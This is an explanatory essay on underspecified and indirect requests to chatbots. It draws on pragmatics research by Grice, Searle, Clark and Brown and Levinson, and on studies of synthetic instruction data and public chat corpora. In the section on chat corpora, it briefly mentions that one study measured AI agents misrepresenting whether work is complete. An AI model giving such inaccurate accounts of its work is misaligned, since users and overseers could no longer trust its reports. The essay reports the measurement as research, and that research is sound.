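# Underspecified and indirect user requests in synthetic instruction data

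## What is an underspecified or indirect request?

An underspecified request leaves out information that a good answer depends on. For example, "Recommend a restaurant" is underspecified if the assistant knows neither the city nor the budget. An indirect request asks for an action through a sentence whose literal form is something else, such as a question about ability ("Can you translate this?") or a complaint ("This paragraph is far too long"). People often make both kinds of request to one another, to be polite or save effort, among other reasons, and they do the same with chatbots.

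Underspecified and indirect requests matter to AI researchers because developers train chat models on example requests, many of which were written by language models. If these synthetic requests are more detailed and direct than the ones people type, chat models are trained on a kind of request that users seldom make.

### Where the example requests come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word over an enormous quantity of text, which gives it knowledge but not the habit of doing what someone asks. Developers add that habit through instruction tuning, which trains the model further on pairs of a request and a good response. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), a study of coding models, gives a typical request: "Write a function that sorts a list of strings by length." The response would be the working function. The request looks complete, but it doesn't specify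 the programming language or whether the shortest string comes first.

The survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources for these pairs: human annotators, a stronger model whose answers the new model copies, and loops in which a model improves its own data. The choice trades quality against scale and cost. Human annotation is slow and expensive, which limits what datasets contain. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *FineInstructions* that many existing sets hold only a few thousand examples, while others recast academic language exercises as instructions using a small number of templates, which makes them narrow and unrealistic.

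Synthetic instruction data, in which a language model writes the requests and usually the responses too, gets around the shortage. In the technique known as Self-Instruct, a model expands a small set of human-written seed prompts into a large and varied collection. The term "synthetic" covers a wide range of data. Patel and colleagues derived about 18 million templates from real users' queries and filled them with material from web documents, so the structure of their requests comes from human writing.

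The natural comparison is with a conversation corpus, a collection of logged exchanges between real people and a chatbot. The training data in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) include two such corpora. WildChat contains conversations between ChatGPT and users who agreed to the logging, and LMSYS-Chat comes from a public demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. The data also include UltraChat, a large set of dialogues in which a model wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns.

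Even real logs such as WildChat contain large families of near-identical automated prompts, some from image-generation and data-labelling bots. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) kept at most five WildChat prompts from any family with the same opening. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered more heavily, reducing 838,000 WildChat conversations to 301,396 by applying a language filter and removing every conversation whose opening message contained a much-repeated seven-word string. A claim about how "real users" write can therefore rest on the whole log or on well under half of it, and the results may differ.

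### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user has a 450-word cover letter for a job as archivist at a city museum, but the advertisement sets a limit of 200 words. The user pastes the letter into a chatbot and adds one line, which could plausibly be any of these four.

| What the user types | Form | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you cut this to 200 words?" | Indirect: literally a question about ability | Nothing that matters much |
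| "Improve this." | Direct | What would count as better |
| "Cut the paragraph about teaching." | Direct | Whether to shorten the paragraph or delete it |
| "The museum wants something much shorter." | Indirect: a hint that names no action | How short, and what to keep |

Indirectness concerns how a request is phrased, and it does not predict how much the request leaves out. "Could you cut this to 200 words?" is indirect but complete. "Improve this" is direct but gives the assistant almost no information about what to change. Classifying the first request as vague because it is not a command mistakes politeness for vagueness.

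Ambiguity is a property of the wording. "Cut" has two distinct senses here, and the user meant one of them. In *Who won the last elections?*, a thesis on underspecified questions, Huang (2025) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness and incompleteness. A vague word such as "expensive" has a sliding standard rather than a short list of readings. A sentence such as "Paracetamol is better" is incomplete because it doesn't say what paracetamol is better than. "Improve this" is both vague and incomplete, but none of its words has two senses.

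Indirect requests are technically ambiguous. "Can you pick me up later?" could be a request or a sincere question about someone's plans. Huang dropped this type of ambiguity from the working classification because it seldom made queries unclear in samples from four question-answering datasets. Those samples contain few requests for editing or drafting, so the finding covers only part of what people ask chatbots to do. Still, it fits common experience, since hardly anyone would take "Could you cut this to 200 words?" as a question about their ability.

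Hidden constraints are requirements the user expects the assistant to meet but does not state. All four lines in the table have them. For example, the shortened letter must still be a letter and must not claim a qualification the user lacks. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) collects cases where such constraints matter more than the request itself. A person who tells an assistant to delete old documents to free up space does not want it to delete active projects or files that have no backup.

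Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term "background desiderata" for a similar idea, standards that a response should meet but that the user might not mention even when asked about the goal. An example is staying in the programming language the user is already using. A clarifying question (one the assistant asks to learn what the user wants) may therefore not reveal hidden constraints. If the assistant asked the user with the cover letter "What are you hoping for?", the user would answer "200 words" and not "please don't invent a degree."

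Underspecification is the broadest of the four. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. An ambiguous word, an unstated constraint or missing information can cause this, but indirect phrasing alone does not.

### A definition in terms of goals

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) defines underspecification formally. A user has a goal, θ, which the chatbot cannot observe, and writes a query, q, which may convey only part of that goal. The query is underspecified when Pr(Θ | Q), the probability of each possible goal given the query, is "unknown and not deterministic". Someone who reads the query therefore cannot be sure which goal the user has, or reliably tell how likely each possible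 goal is.

The cover letter makes this concrete. Say the user could have any one of three goals. The probabilities below are invented.

| Request | Cut to 200 words, keep the main points | Rewrite around the duties in the advertisement | Polish the prose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you cut this to 200 words?" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "The museum wants something much shorter." | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
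| "Improve this." | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Only the request in the first row is fully specified, and it is indirect. An assistant that assumes the most likely goal behind "Improve this" will polish the prose, which is not what the user wants in three cases out of five.

Taken literally, the definition counts nearly every request as underspecified. If "cut to 200 words" is split into finer goals, such as keeping or dropping the anecdote, the 1.00 is divided among them too. The sorting function would also count as underspecified. Herlihy and colleagues address this by grading severity. A query is critically underspecified if it is difficult to answer well without the missing factors, and has a minor gap if a good answer is possible anyway. Otherwise it is sufficient. In practice, these grades determine which gaps count, and assigning them requires a judgment about what matters. Their classifier,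 itself a language model, graded this query as critical: "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car." By this grading, more than 23 percent of the 600 real queries they sampled were critical.

It is hard to judge from a log whether a query is underspecified, because the log does not contain the user's true goal, θ. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable annotators may disagree when they cannot see that goal. For example, a reader of "Improve this" does not know whether the user had something specific in mind or would have been happy with any tidier version.

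One way to know exactly what a request leaves out is to build it from a known goal. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) start with a highly detailed description of an image, break it into single details, remove some of them, and have a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. They can then score an assistant by the share of the missing details, weighted by importance, that it recovers by asking.

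The goals behind the constructed requests are known, but a program chose which details to omit. The more important a detail is, the more likely the program is to remove it. People presumably tend to do the opposite and leave out what seems obvious or trivial, though they sometimes misjudge. Logged requests have natural omissions but unknown goals, so no dataset of either kind has both natural omissions and known goals.

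### Who can fill the gap

Two requests can be equally incomplete by the formal definition and still call for opposite responses, because the missing piece sits in different places.

Sometimes a competent reader can infer what the user left out. The user did not say to keep the letter in English or to leave the museum's name in it, and nobody would ask. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed their test scenarios so that an assistant can discover every unstated constraint by checking the information available to it. For example, if a user says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment, the calendar shows the appointment, and a thoughtful assistant would let emergency contacts through. Asking a question in such cases wastes the user's time, so the assistant should fill the gap and mention its guess if the guess is at all risky.

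Yang and colleagues measured how often models fill such gaps. They drew up 60 plausible requirements across three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), then wrote prompts that each omitted half of a task's requirements. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model satisfied an omitted requirement more than 98 percent of the time. The share of such cases was 70.7 percent for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9 percent for conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

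This is decent evidence that some omissions are much easier to fill than others, but it does not show that the models inferred anything. A model that opens every answer with a summary will pass whenever the user wanted one. Yang and colleagues suspect that models learned the common format preferences in training.

Other gaps require information that only the user has. If the user has not pasted the advertisement, a reader cannot work out the 200-word limit from the letter. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, sort missing context into facts about the user, such as expertise or location, and facts about the answer wanted, such as its length or audience. For someone baking a first pumpkin pie, the open questions include dietary restrictions and the number of servings. A reader who doesn't know the user can only guess at these.

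Which of the two cases a request falls into depends on the context. Once the advertisement is in the conversation, the model can look up the word limit. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gives a borderline example from a block-building task. The instruction is to stack four green blocks, then stack blue blocks beside them, without saying how many. The green stack suggests four blue blocks but doesn't settle the number. Gemini and Claude asked how many to use. GPT also asked, but added a guess that the blue stack should be four blocks tall too.

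Whether to ask also depends on how burdensome the question is and how bad a mistake would be. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that an assistant should ask only if the expected value of acting on the answer, minus the burden of asking and answering, is greater than the value of acting at once. To apply this to the invented table, suppose the right version of the letter is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question that settles the goal places a burden of 0.10 on the user. Asking is then worth 0.90 for either incomplete request. Acting at once is worth 0.70 on the hint and 0.40 on "Improve this", so the assistant should ask both times.

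If the user can correct a bad draft, but reading it and explaining the problem subtracts 0.25 from the payoff, the expected payoff of acting on the hint rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.925, which is better than asking. Acting on "Improve this" rises only to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85, so asking is still better. Both requests are underspecified, so a dataset that paired every incomplete request with a clarifying question would wrongly teach a model to ask about the hint.

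The simple division into reader and user misses cases where the user does not know the answer either. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, gives the example of asking an ordinary user for the internal state of the cache manager. The answer might be very useful, but the user cannot supply it. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) concludes that the response to patients seeking help should depend on who can reliably resolve the uncertainty, and that the assistant should change the kind of help it offers if the patient cannot. With the cover letter, that might mean supplying a short and a long version, or telling the user where employers usually state a length limit.

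### What "underrepresented" has to mean

Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that well-specified queries may be over-represented in fine-tuning. They had in mind training on human preferences, where annotators compare single answers, but the same suspicion applies to synthetic instruction data. To test it, one needs a claim that could turn out false. For a given label L (say, "critically underspecified"), a kind of task t and a position in the conversation p, the claim is

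share of L in the synthetic set, given t and p < share of L in real use, given t and p.

Both sides of a comparison need the same label, because the choice of label can outweigh every other difference between them. Malaviya and colleagues had a model classify 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, allowing several labels per query. It marked 1.87 percent as ambiguous, 18.27 percent as incomplete, 18.69 percent as subjective and 76.17 percent as open-ended. The rate of underspecification in that sample could therefore be low or high, depending on which label counts as underspecified.

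Comparisons across studies are even less reliable. Huang describes IN3, a dataset of 1,369 tasks that GPT-4 generated from human-written seeds. IN3's annotations label about 80 percent of these tasks vague, while Herlihy and colleagues found that 23 percent of real queries were underspecified. This difference doesn't show that synthetic requests are more than three times as underspecified as human ones, because IN3 was designed to study vague requests and defines vagueness broadly. For example, it labels "Find the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo" vague because the request gives no travel dates.

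A difference in task mix can also create a gap between real and synthetic data. Suppose that in both, 40 percent of editing requests and 10 percent of factual questions are underspecified. If the real corpus is 70 percent editing requests and the synthetic set is 30 percent, with factual questions making up the rest, the overall underspecified shares are 31 and 19 percent. A model trained on the synthetic set would get fewer underspecified examples, which may matter. But the remedy would be to add editing tasks, because the generator already underspecifies each type of request as often as real users do.

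Whether a request is underspecified depends partly on its position in the conversation, because later messages rely on earlier ones. "Make it shorter" is unclear as a first message but clear as a fifth if the conversation already contains the letter and the word limit. Annotators therefore need to see the messages that precede the one they are labeling, and first messages need to be compared with other first messages. Many synthetic datasets consist of single exchanges, so comparing them with every message in a chat log would make real users look far vaguer than they are.

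## Why do people ask for things indirectly or leave things out?

People phrase requests indirectly mainly to be polite, and they leave things out mainly to save effort. A chatbot cannot take offence at a blunt command, so politeness may give people little reason to be indirect with one. But typing still takes effort, so they still have a reason to leave things out. Most of what linguists and psychologists know about either habit comes from requests between people.

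### How a hearer gets from the words to the request

The standard account starts with the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to follow a "cooperative principle", which is to contribute whatever the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice spelled this out in four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as is required, and no more.
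- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief.

Davies (2000) gives an example of how hearers use these expectations. One person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply doesn't mention milk, but the first person assumes it is relevant and concludes that the milk has run out and that more is coming. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. The hint "The museum wants something much shorter" works the same way, because it is only relevant to a chatbot if the user wants the letter shortened.

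The maxim of Quantity also explains why a good request leaves things out. A user who specified that the shortened letter should stay in English would be giving more information than the task requires. But the speaker has to guess how much is required, because that depends on what the hearer can work out alone. The maxims can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the hearer wants and saying something without enough evidence. A user who has forgotten the museum's word limit faces this choice, and asking for a "much shorter" letter is more honest than inventing a number.

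The philosopher John Searle applied Grice's reasoning to requests. Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, a paper first published in 1975, deals with cases where speakers mean what they say and also mean something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" makes a statement and, by making it, a request. Searle's best-known example is "Can you pass the salt?" In slightly simplified form, the hearer could reason as follows:

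1. The speaker has asked whether I am able to pass the salt.
2. The speaker is presumably cooperating, so the question has some point.
3. Nothing about this dinner suggests a theoretical interest in my abilities.
4. The speaker probably knows already that the answer is yes.
5. So this is probably more than a question.
6. A request only makes sense if the hearer is able to carry it out.
7. So the speaker has asked whether a condition for requesting the salt holds.
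8. People at dinner use salt and pass it to each other.
9. So the speaker has brought up a condition for a request that he or she probably wants me to fulfil.
10. I can see no other likely purpose, so the speaker is probably asking me to pass the salt.

The sixth step explains why "can you" is such a common way to ask. Ability is one of the conditions a request depends on, and a speaker can make a request by mentioning any of them. Ruytenbeek (2024), in *Indirectness*, gives the examples "You will shut the door", which refers to the hearer's future action, and "I would like you to shut the door", which refers to the speaker's wish. Both name the wanted action, whereas "It's cold in here" leaves the hearer to work out whether to shut a window, turn on the heating or just agree.

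Linguists usually call "Can you shut the door?" a conventional indirect request and "It's cold in here" a non-conventional one, but Ruytenbeek argues that complaining about a bad state of affairs is also a conventional way to ask for something. When annotators count indirect requests in a dataset, the category they assign to "This paragraph is far too long" would therefore depend on whose definition they follow.

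### Do people actually reason this way?

Ten steps are a lot for a request that people grant without thinking. *Marcelo Dascal and the Literal Meaning Debates* (2002) describes the traditional view that hearers must always work out the literal meaning before any other. The psychologist Herbert Clark tentatively proposed a model of this kind, but gave it up after studying responses to indirect requests for *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979).

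Clark's method was simple. A caller telephoned 950 businesses around San Francisco, asked each one a question and wrote down the reply. If the merchant took the literal question seriously, the reply should include a "yes" or a "no". If the merchant treated the question as a polite formality, the reply should go straight to the information. In the first experiment the caller wanted to know when shops closed, and put the question to 30 shops in each of these forms:

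| What the caller asked | Merchants who answered the literal question |
|---|---|
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0% |
| "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" | 24% |
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 72% |
| "I was wondering whether you close before seven tonight?" | 63% |

No merchant replied "yes, I could". Of the seven who answered "Would you mind?", six said yes and then gave the closing time, although "yes" literally meant that they did mind. Clark's preferred explanation is that they were answering a simpler question, "Will you tell me?", which the familiar phrase had brought to mind.

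The four forms differ in several ways at once, so this experiment cannot show that familiar wording caused the difference. A later experiment with bank clerks tested this more directly. The caller asked either "Can you tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account?" or the same question beginning with "Are you able to". Both are literally questions about ability, but only "can you" is an idiomatic way to make a request. Sixteen percent of clerks answered the literal question when it began with "Can you", compared with 35 percent when it began with "Are you able to".

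A "yes" is an imperfect sign of how someone understood a question, because people also say it to be polite. When Stanford students were asked "Could you tell me the time?" by other students, 47 percent answered the literal question, a much higher share than among merchants on the telephone. Clark attributed the difference to courtesy between people who were face to face and might meet again. The comparisons within each experiment are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

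Clark concluded that hearers work out the literal and indirect meanings together, using the wording and the situation as each becomes available. In reading-time experiments by Schweller, which Clark cites, people understood conventional request forms faster as requests than as literal questions. They understood unconventional forms faster as literal questions.

Raymond Gibbs (1983) tested this question more directly in *Do People Always Process the Literal Meanings of Indirect Requests?* Participants read short stories that ended in a sentence such as "Can't you be friendly?", then judged whether another string of words was a proper sentence. Readers who have just worked out a meaning should find a paraphrase of it easier to judge. After stories that made the sentence a request, paraphrases of the request became easier to judge, but paraphrases of the literal question did not. More recent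 experiments that Ruytenbeek reviews also suggest that people can understand an indirect request without first taking it as a question or statement.

Searle's steps show why hearers can reasonably take the question as a request, but they need not go through the steps each time. A familiar form such as "Could you cut this to 200 words?" takes almost no extra effort to understand. A hint takes more, because the hearer has to work out the wanted action from the context.

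### How hearers fill in what a speaker leaves out

In Clark's last experiment, a caller telephoned 200 restaurants in and around Palo Alto and asked about credit cards without mentioning an important detail, which cards she had. Five cards were in use there. Only the noun phrase at the end of "Do you accept …?" changed between calls.

Clark summarised the replies with two probabilities: *q*, the chance that a hearer takes the literal question seriously, and *r*, the chance that the hearer also takes it as a request for more information, here a list of accepted cards. Let *a* be the share of replies that only say yes, *b* the share that say yes and add the list, and *c* the share that only give the list, so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. Then

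*q* = *a* + *b* and *r* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

For "any kinds of credit cards", 10 percent of the restaurants that accepted cards just said yes, 56 percent said yes and listed them, and 33 percent only listed them. After correcting for rounding, that gives *q* = 0.67 and *r* = 56/66 = 0.85. The results for restaurants that could answer yes were:

| "Do you accept …?" | Took the literal question seriously (*q*) | Also took it as a request for a list (*r*) |
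|---|---|---|
| "Master Charge cards" | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| "American Express cards" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "credit cards" | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| "any kinds of credit cards" | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Clark argues that restaurateurs inferred the caller's plan from her wording. Someone who asks about Master Charge probably has that card, so a yes is all she needs. Someone who asks about "credit cards" probably has most or all of them, so a yes is likely to be enough. But "any kinds" suggests that she has several cards and needs to check them against a list.

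When the caller asked about "credit cards" or "any kinds of credit cards", 38 percent of the restaurants that took no cards told her that they accepted personal checks. She hadn't asked about checks, but they had inferred that she wanted to pay with something other than cash.

Users rely on this kind of help when they leave details out. It worked because the caller and the restaurateur shared a good deal of knowledge, including which cards existed and which were common. Without that knowledge, the restaurateur could not have inferred much from the difference between "credit cards" and "any kinds of credit cards". The restaurateurs also responded differently from one another. About half of those who said yes to "credit cards" went on to list them, and Clark thinks most were unsure whether the caller wanted a list.

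### Politeness

Clark suggests that politeness is the main reason for indirect requests. Someone who tells a friend "Loan me $100" presumes an authority they don't have. "Can you loan me $100?" lets the friend decline without refusing outright, by saying that money is short this month. Hints leave even more room to decline. Clark imagines someone asking a housemate "What did you think of *Vanity Fair*?" in the hope that the housemate will return the book to the library. The housemate can take the hint or just talk about the novel.

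Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned this idea into a general theory in *Politeness* (1987), which first appeared in 1978. They start from the notion of face, the public self-image that people want to protect. Face includes the wish to have others' approval and the wish to act without interference. A request threatens the second wish, because it puts pressure on the hearer to do something. Brown and Levinson estimate the weight of the threat as

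*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*,

where *D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is the size of the imposition in their culture. When *W* is small, the speaker can use a plain command. As it grows, the speaker turns to friendly or deferential wording, then to hints, and finally may not ask at all. Asking a sister to pass the salt has a low *W*. Asking a new manager for a week off has a high one.

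The theory explains more about why speakers soften a request than about which form they pick. *What Makes Some Indirect Speech Acts Conventional?* (Gibbs, 1986) proposes that speakers try to name whatever is most likely to stop the hearer from complying. If a shop might not stock an item, a customer asks "Do you have …?" If a colleague might be unwilling to help, "Would you mind …?" fits better. When Gibbs gave participants scenarios with different obstacles, their requests tended to address the obstacle in the scenario. Readers also understood requests faster when the wording matched the obstacle.

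On this view, an indirect request can contain more information than a command would. A user who asks "Can you read this scan?" is requesting a transcription and also showing that they are not sure the assistant can read images. Rewriting the request as "Transcribe this scan" would remove that doubt, and a model trained on the rewritten data would have fewer chances to learn to reply that the scan is too blurred.

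Brown and Levinson rank hints near the polite end of their scale. Shoshana Blum-Kulka (1987) tested this in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* by asking speakers of Hebrew and English to rate requests for directness and, separately, for politeness. They rated hints the most indirect but gave the highest politeness ratings to conventional forms such as "Could you …?" Blum-Kulka argues that a polite request has to avoid both pressuring the hearer and making them work to find out what the speaker wants, and that hints avoid only the pressure.

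Cultures also differ in how directly people make requests. In *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*, Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper (1989) compared requests across languages using discourse completion, in which participants read a short scene and a dialogue with one line missing, then write the line. In one scene, a student needs the kitchen for a dinner that evening, but the roommate has left it in a mess. The researchers sorted the answers into nine strategies, from plain imperatives to mild hints, and grouped these as direct, conventionally indirect or hinting.

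Conventionally indirect requests were the largest group in all five populations. Direct requests varied most, from about a tenth among speakers of Australian English to about two fifths among speakers of Argentinian Spanish, with German, Canadian French and Hebrew in between. Hints made up less than a tenth in every population. These figures roughly agree with a 1981 study by Gibbs, in which more than 80 percent of participants' requests were indirect in some way.

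Because of this variation, synthetic requests in the style of Australian English would include too few direct requests to represent Argentinian users. The method is limited because participants wrote what they thought they would say, usually with plenty of time to think. Each scene also told them what to ask for, so the study can show how people phrase an assigned request, but it shows very little about which details they leave out when they have their own goal.

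### Saving effort

Clark gives an example of a request that is shortened for reasons other than politeness. A traveller who stops a stranger on a busy street needs a full sentence, such as "Will you please take me to Grand Central Station?" In a taxi, "Grand Central Station" is enough. The driver already expects a request for a ride, so the passenger only has to supply the destination.

Steven Piantadosi, Harry Tily and Edward Gibson (2012) generalised this in *The Communicative Function of Ambiguity in Language*. Their argument uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is about a message. If *M* is the meaning and *C* is the context, then

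*H*(*M* | *C*) ≤ *H*(*M*),

which says that on average, knowing the context never increases uncertainty about the meaning and usually reduces it. An efficient language therefore leaves out whatever the context supplies, and its sentences look ambiguous to anyone who sees them without the context.

Suppose a stranger might want any of eight services involving any of 16 places, with every combination equally likely. Identifying the request takes log₂ 8 + log₂ 16 = 3 + 4 = 7 bits. In a taxi, the service is obvious, so the 4 bits that identify the place are enough. A passenger can therefore say only "Grand Central Station" and leave out the 3 bits that would identify the service.

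Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short, easy words, because context usually shows which meaning is intended. They found support for this in English, German and Dutch, where words that are shorter, more frequent and easier to pronounce tend to have more meanings. Their evidence is about individual words, so applying it to whole requests is an extrapolation.

The telephone replies in Clark's study offer more direct evidence that people shorten what they say when the context allows it. When the caller asked "What time do you close tonight?", 72 percent of the merchants who gave a time used a fragment such as "nine o'clock". When she asked "Do you close before seven tonight?", only 26 percent did. Only the first question supplies the rest of the sentence, although Clark notes that the forms also differ in how conventional they are.

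Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that people in a conversation try to minimise the joint effort of understanding each other. A speaker may give a rough description and let the other person ask for more if needed, because this is often easier than composing a perfect one. How far people take this depends on the medium. Typing is slower than talking, which favours short messages, but a typist can't see a puzzled look halfway through a sentence, so mistakes take longer to notice.

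A small calculation shows when an omission pays off. Say that stating a detail takes the user *e* seconds, that the assistant guesses it correctly with probability *p*, and that a wrong guess costs the user *c* seconds to notice and fix. Leaving the detail out saves time when

*e* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *e*/*c*.

If a detail takes 6 seconds to type and a wrong guess wastes 60, omitting it saves time on average only if the assistant guesses right more than 90 percent of the time. If a faster assistant reduces the wasted time to 20 seconds, the threshold falls to 70 percent. Users could therefore start to leave out more even if the assistant's guesses got no better, because trying again would take less time.

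A person typing a request can weigh the time saved by leaving out a detail against the risk of having to read a bad draft. A language model writing a synthetic request doesn't save time by leaving out a detail or have to read the resulting draft. It may still produce short requests, because it has learned from text by people who were saving effort.

### What to expect when the addressee is a machine

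The two motives lead to different predictions about how people write to chatbots. In Brown and Levinson's terms, a chatbot has no face to threaten. It has no power over the user, and a request hardly imposes on it, so *W*, the seriousness of the face threat, should be close to zero and plain commands should be enough. If politeness is the main cause of indirectness, "could you" and "would you mind" should be rarer in requests to chatbots than in requests to people.

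If saving effort is what matters, users should go on leaving things out, and should leave out more as models get better at guessing. The two motives can also affect the same kind of message differently:

| Kind of message | If people are protecting face | If people are saving effort |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you shorten this, please?" | Becomes rarer with a machine | Becomes rarer, because it is longer than "Shorten this" |
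| "Too long." | Becomes rarer | Stays common, or grows |
| A pasted letter with no instruction | No clear prediction | Stays common, or grows |

People may have less need to be polite to a chatbot, and "could you" takes extra typing, so a drop in such questions would not show whether politeness or economy explains indirect requests. Short hints such as "too long" are a better test. Between people, they may be a tactful way to avoid giving an order. With a chatbot, they are mainly quick to type, so if they remain common there, economy is the more likely reason.

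Habit complicates the prediction about politeness. Clark points out that greetings can lose their literal meaning over time. "How are you feeling today?" is still a real question, "How are you?" is barely one, and "How do you do?" no longer is. "Can you" may have partly lost its literal meaning in the same way. For many English speakers it may just be how a request begins, and they could use it with a machine without thinking about the machine's feelings.

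The prediction about omission depends on how much context the chatbot has. A taxi driver can use the setting to interpret three words, but a chatbot at the start of a new conversation is often closer to the stranger on the street. Users accustomed to talking with colleagues may leave out details that a colleague would know but the chatbot doesn't have. They then save effort on the request but get a worse answer.

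Gordon Briggs, Tom Williams and Matthias Scheutz (2017) report in *Enabling Robots to Understand Indirect Speech Acts in Task-Based Interactions* that people often phrased their instructions to a robot indirectly, especially in settings with well-established customs, such as ordering a meal. In a follow-up, *"Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!"* (2018), Williams, Scheutz and colleagues studied people interacting with a robot that could not understand indirect requests and, as the title suggests, replied to them literally. In the setting with well-established customs, people kept making indirect requests even after the robot had shown that it did not understand them.

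This counts against the simple prediction that politeness disappears when the hearer is a machine. It also fits the economy account poorly, since repeating a form that has just failed wastes effort. Habit fits best, because people ask "Could I have …?" in restaurants and seem to keep doing so when the waiter is a robot. But ordering from a robot in a staged restaurant prompts people to use restaurant manners, and typing into a text box may not. The participants were also speaking, which takes less effort per word than typing, so the experiments are a weak test of whether chatbot users leave out more. Logs of real chatbot use would be better evidence for both effects.

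## How often do chatbot users leave out what the answer depends on?

Published estimates range from about a fifth of requests to just over half. Most of the difference comes from how the studies define an important omission. Both studies behind these estimates, from 2024, used language models for the labelling and could not ask users what they had wanted. A third figure, that people type out a whole task only 34 percent of the time, is based on a misreading of its source.

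### Where the conversations come from

Companies keep ordinary chatbot conversations private, so outside researchers work with public corpora. The people in these corpora had all agreed, in some form, to let strangers read what they typed, which may have affected what they asked for and how much they explained.

OpenAssistant, released in 2023, was created to give developers open training data. Volunteers made up the prompts and other volunteers wrote the assistant's replies, so it is not really a log of chatbot use. The prompt writers usually didn't need the help they asked for. For example, someone who asked how to shorten a letter usually had no actual letter. They had a reason to include details, because a stranger had to understand the prompt and answer it by hand. But a volunteer who would never use the reply lost nothing if the prompt was vague.

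LMSYS-Chat-1M, also from 2023, contains a million conversations from a public demo and from Chatbot Arena, a model comparison site. Many visitors to such a site want to see what the models can do. Test questions, such as riddles, tend to be complete because the tester needs to be able to recognize a right answer.

WildChat is closer to everyday use. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to anyone who agreed to the release of their de-identified chats (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). The service ran on Hugging Face, a site for people who build and share AI models, so technical users are probably overrepresented. In a sample of about 100,000 conversations, two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

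Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected the 142,808 conversations in ShareChat from links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude made public between April 2023 and October 2025. In the language-filtered version that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes, 73 percent of the conversations come from ChatGPT and less than 1 percent from Claude.

WildChat users consented before typing anything, but ShareChat users published a link after they had read the answers. Someone whose vague request led to a useless reply has little reason to share the conversation. The corpora don't show how the method of collection affects omissions, so the table gives my best guess in each case.

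| Corpus | Who was typing | Likely effect on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers inventing prompts for training data | Unclear |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors trying out or comparing models | Fewer, because test questions tend to be complete |
| WildChat | People who accepted logging in return for free access | Unclear, though they may hold back private details |
| ShareChat | People who published the conversation afterwards | Fewer, because failed exchanges are less worth sharing |

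A difference between two corpora would also be hard to interpret. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* compares ShareChat with American conversations from WildChat, and notes that the comparison can't separate the effect of collection method from the effects of geography and model version.

Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, could check public data against private use, which outsiders can't do. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of the roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations. They used another model to count how often the replies showed any of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, then compared these rates with estimates from private ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the WildChat rates were off by a factor of about three on average. For the six kinds of behaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting whether work is complete, the errors were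 about 37 times larger than for the rest.

Being off by a factor of three is a good result for behaviours whose rates differ by a factor of thousands, but it would make an estimate of omissions almost useless. If 23 percent of the requests in a public corpus were critically underspecified, the private rate could be anywhere from 8 to 69 percent. The study also tested how new models respond to old conversations, so its results don't show whether people still phrase their requests as they did in 2023.

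### The OpenAssistant count

The best-known count is by Herlihy and colleagues. They started with more than 10,000 OpenAssistant conversations, kept the roughly 40 percent that had an English query of at least three words, and drew 600 queries at random. GPT-4 labelled each query as sufficient, having a minor gap, or critically underspecified. It labelled more than 23 percent critically underspecified, not counting those with minor gaps.

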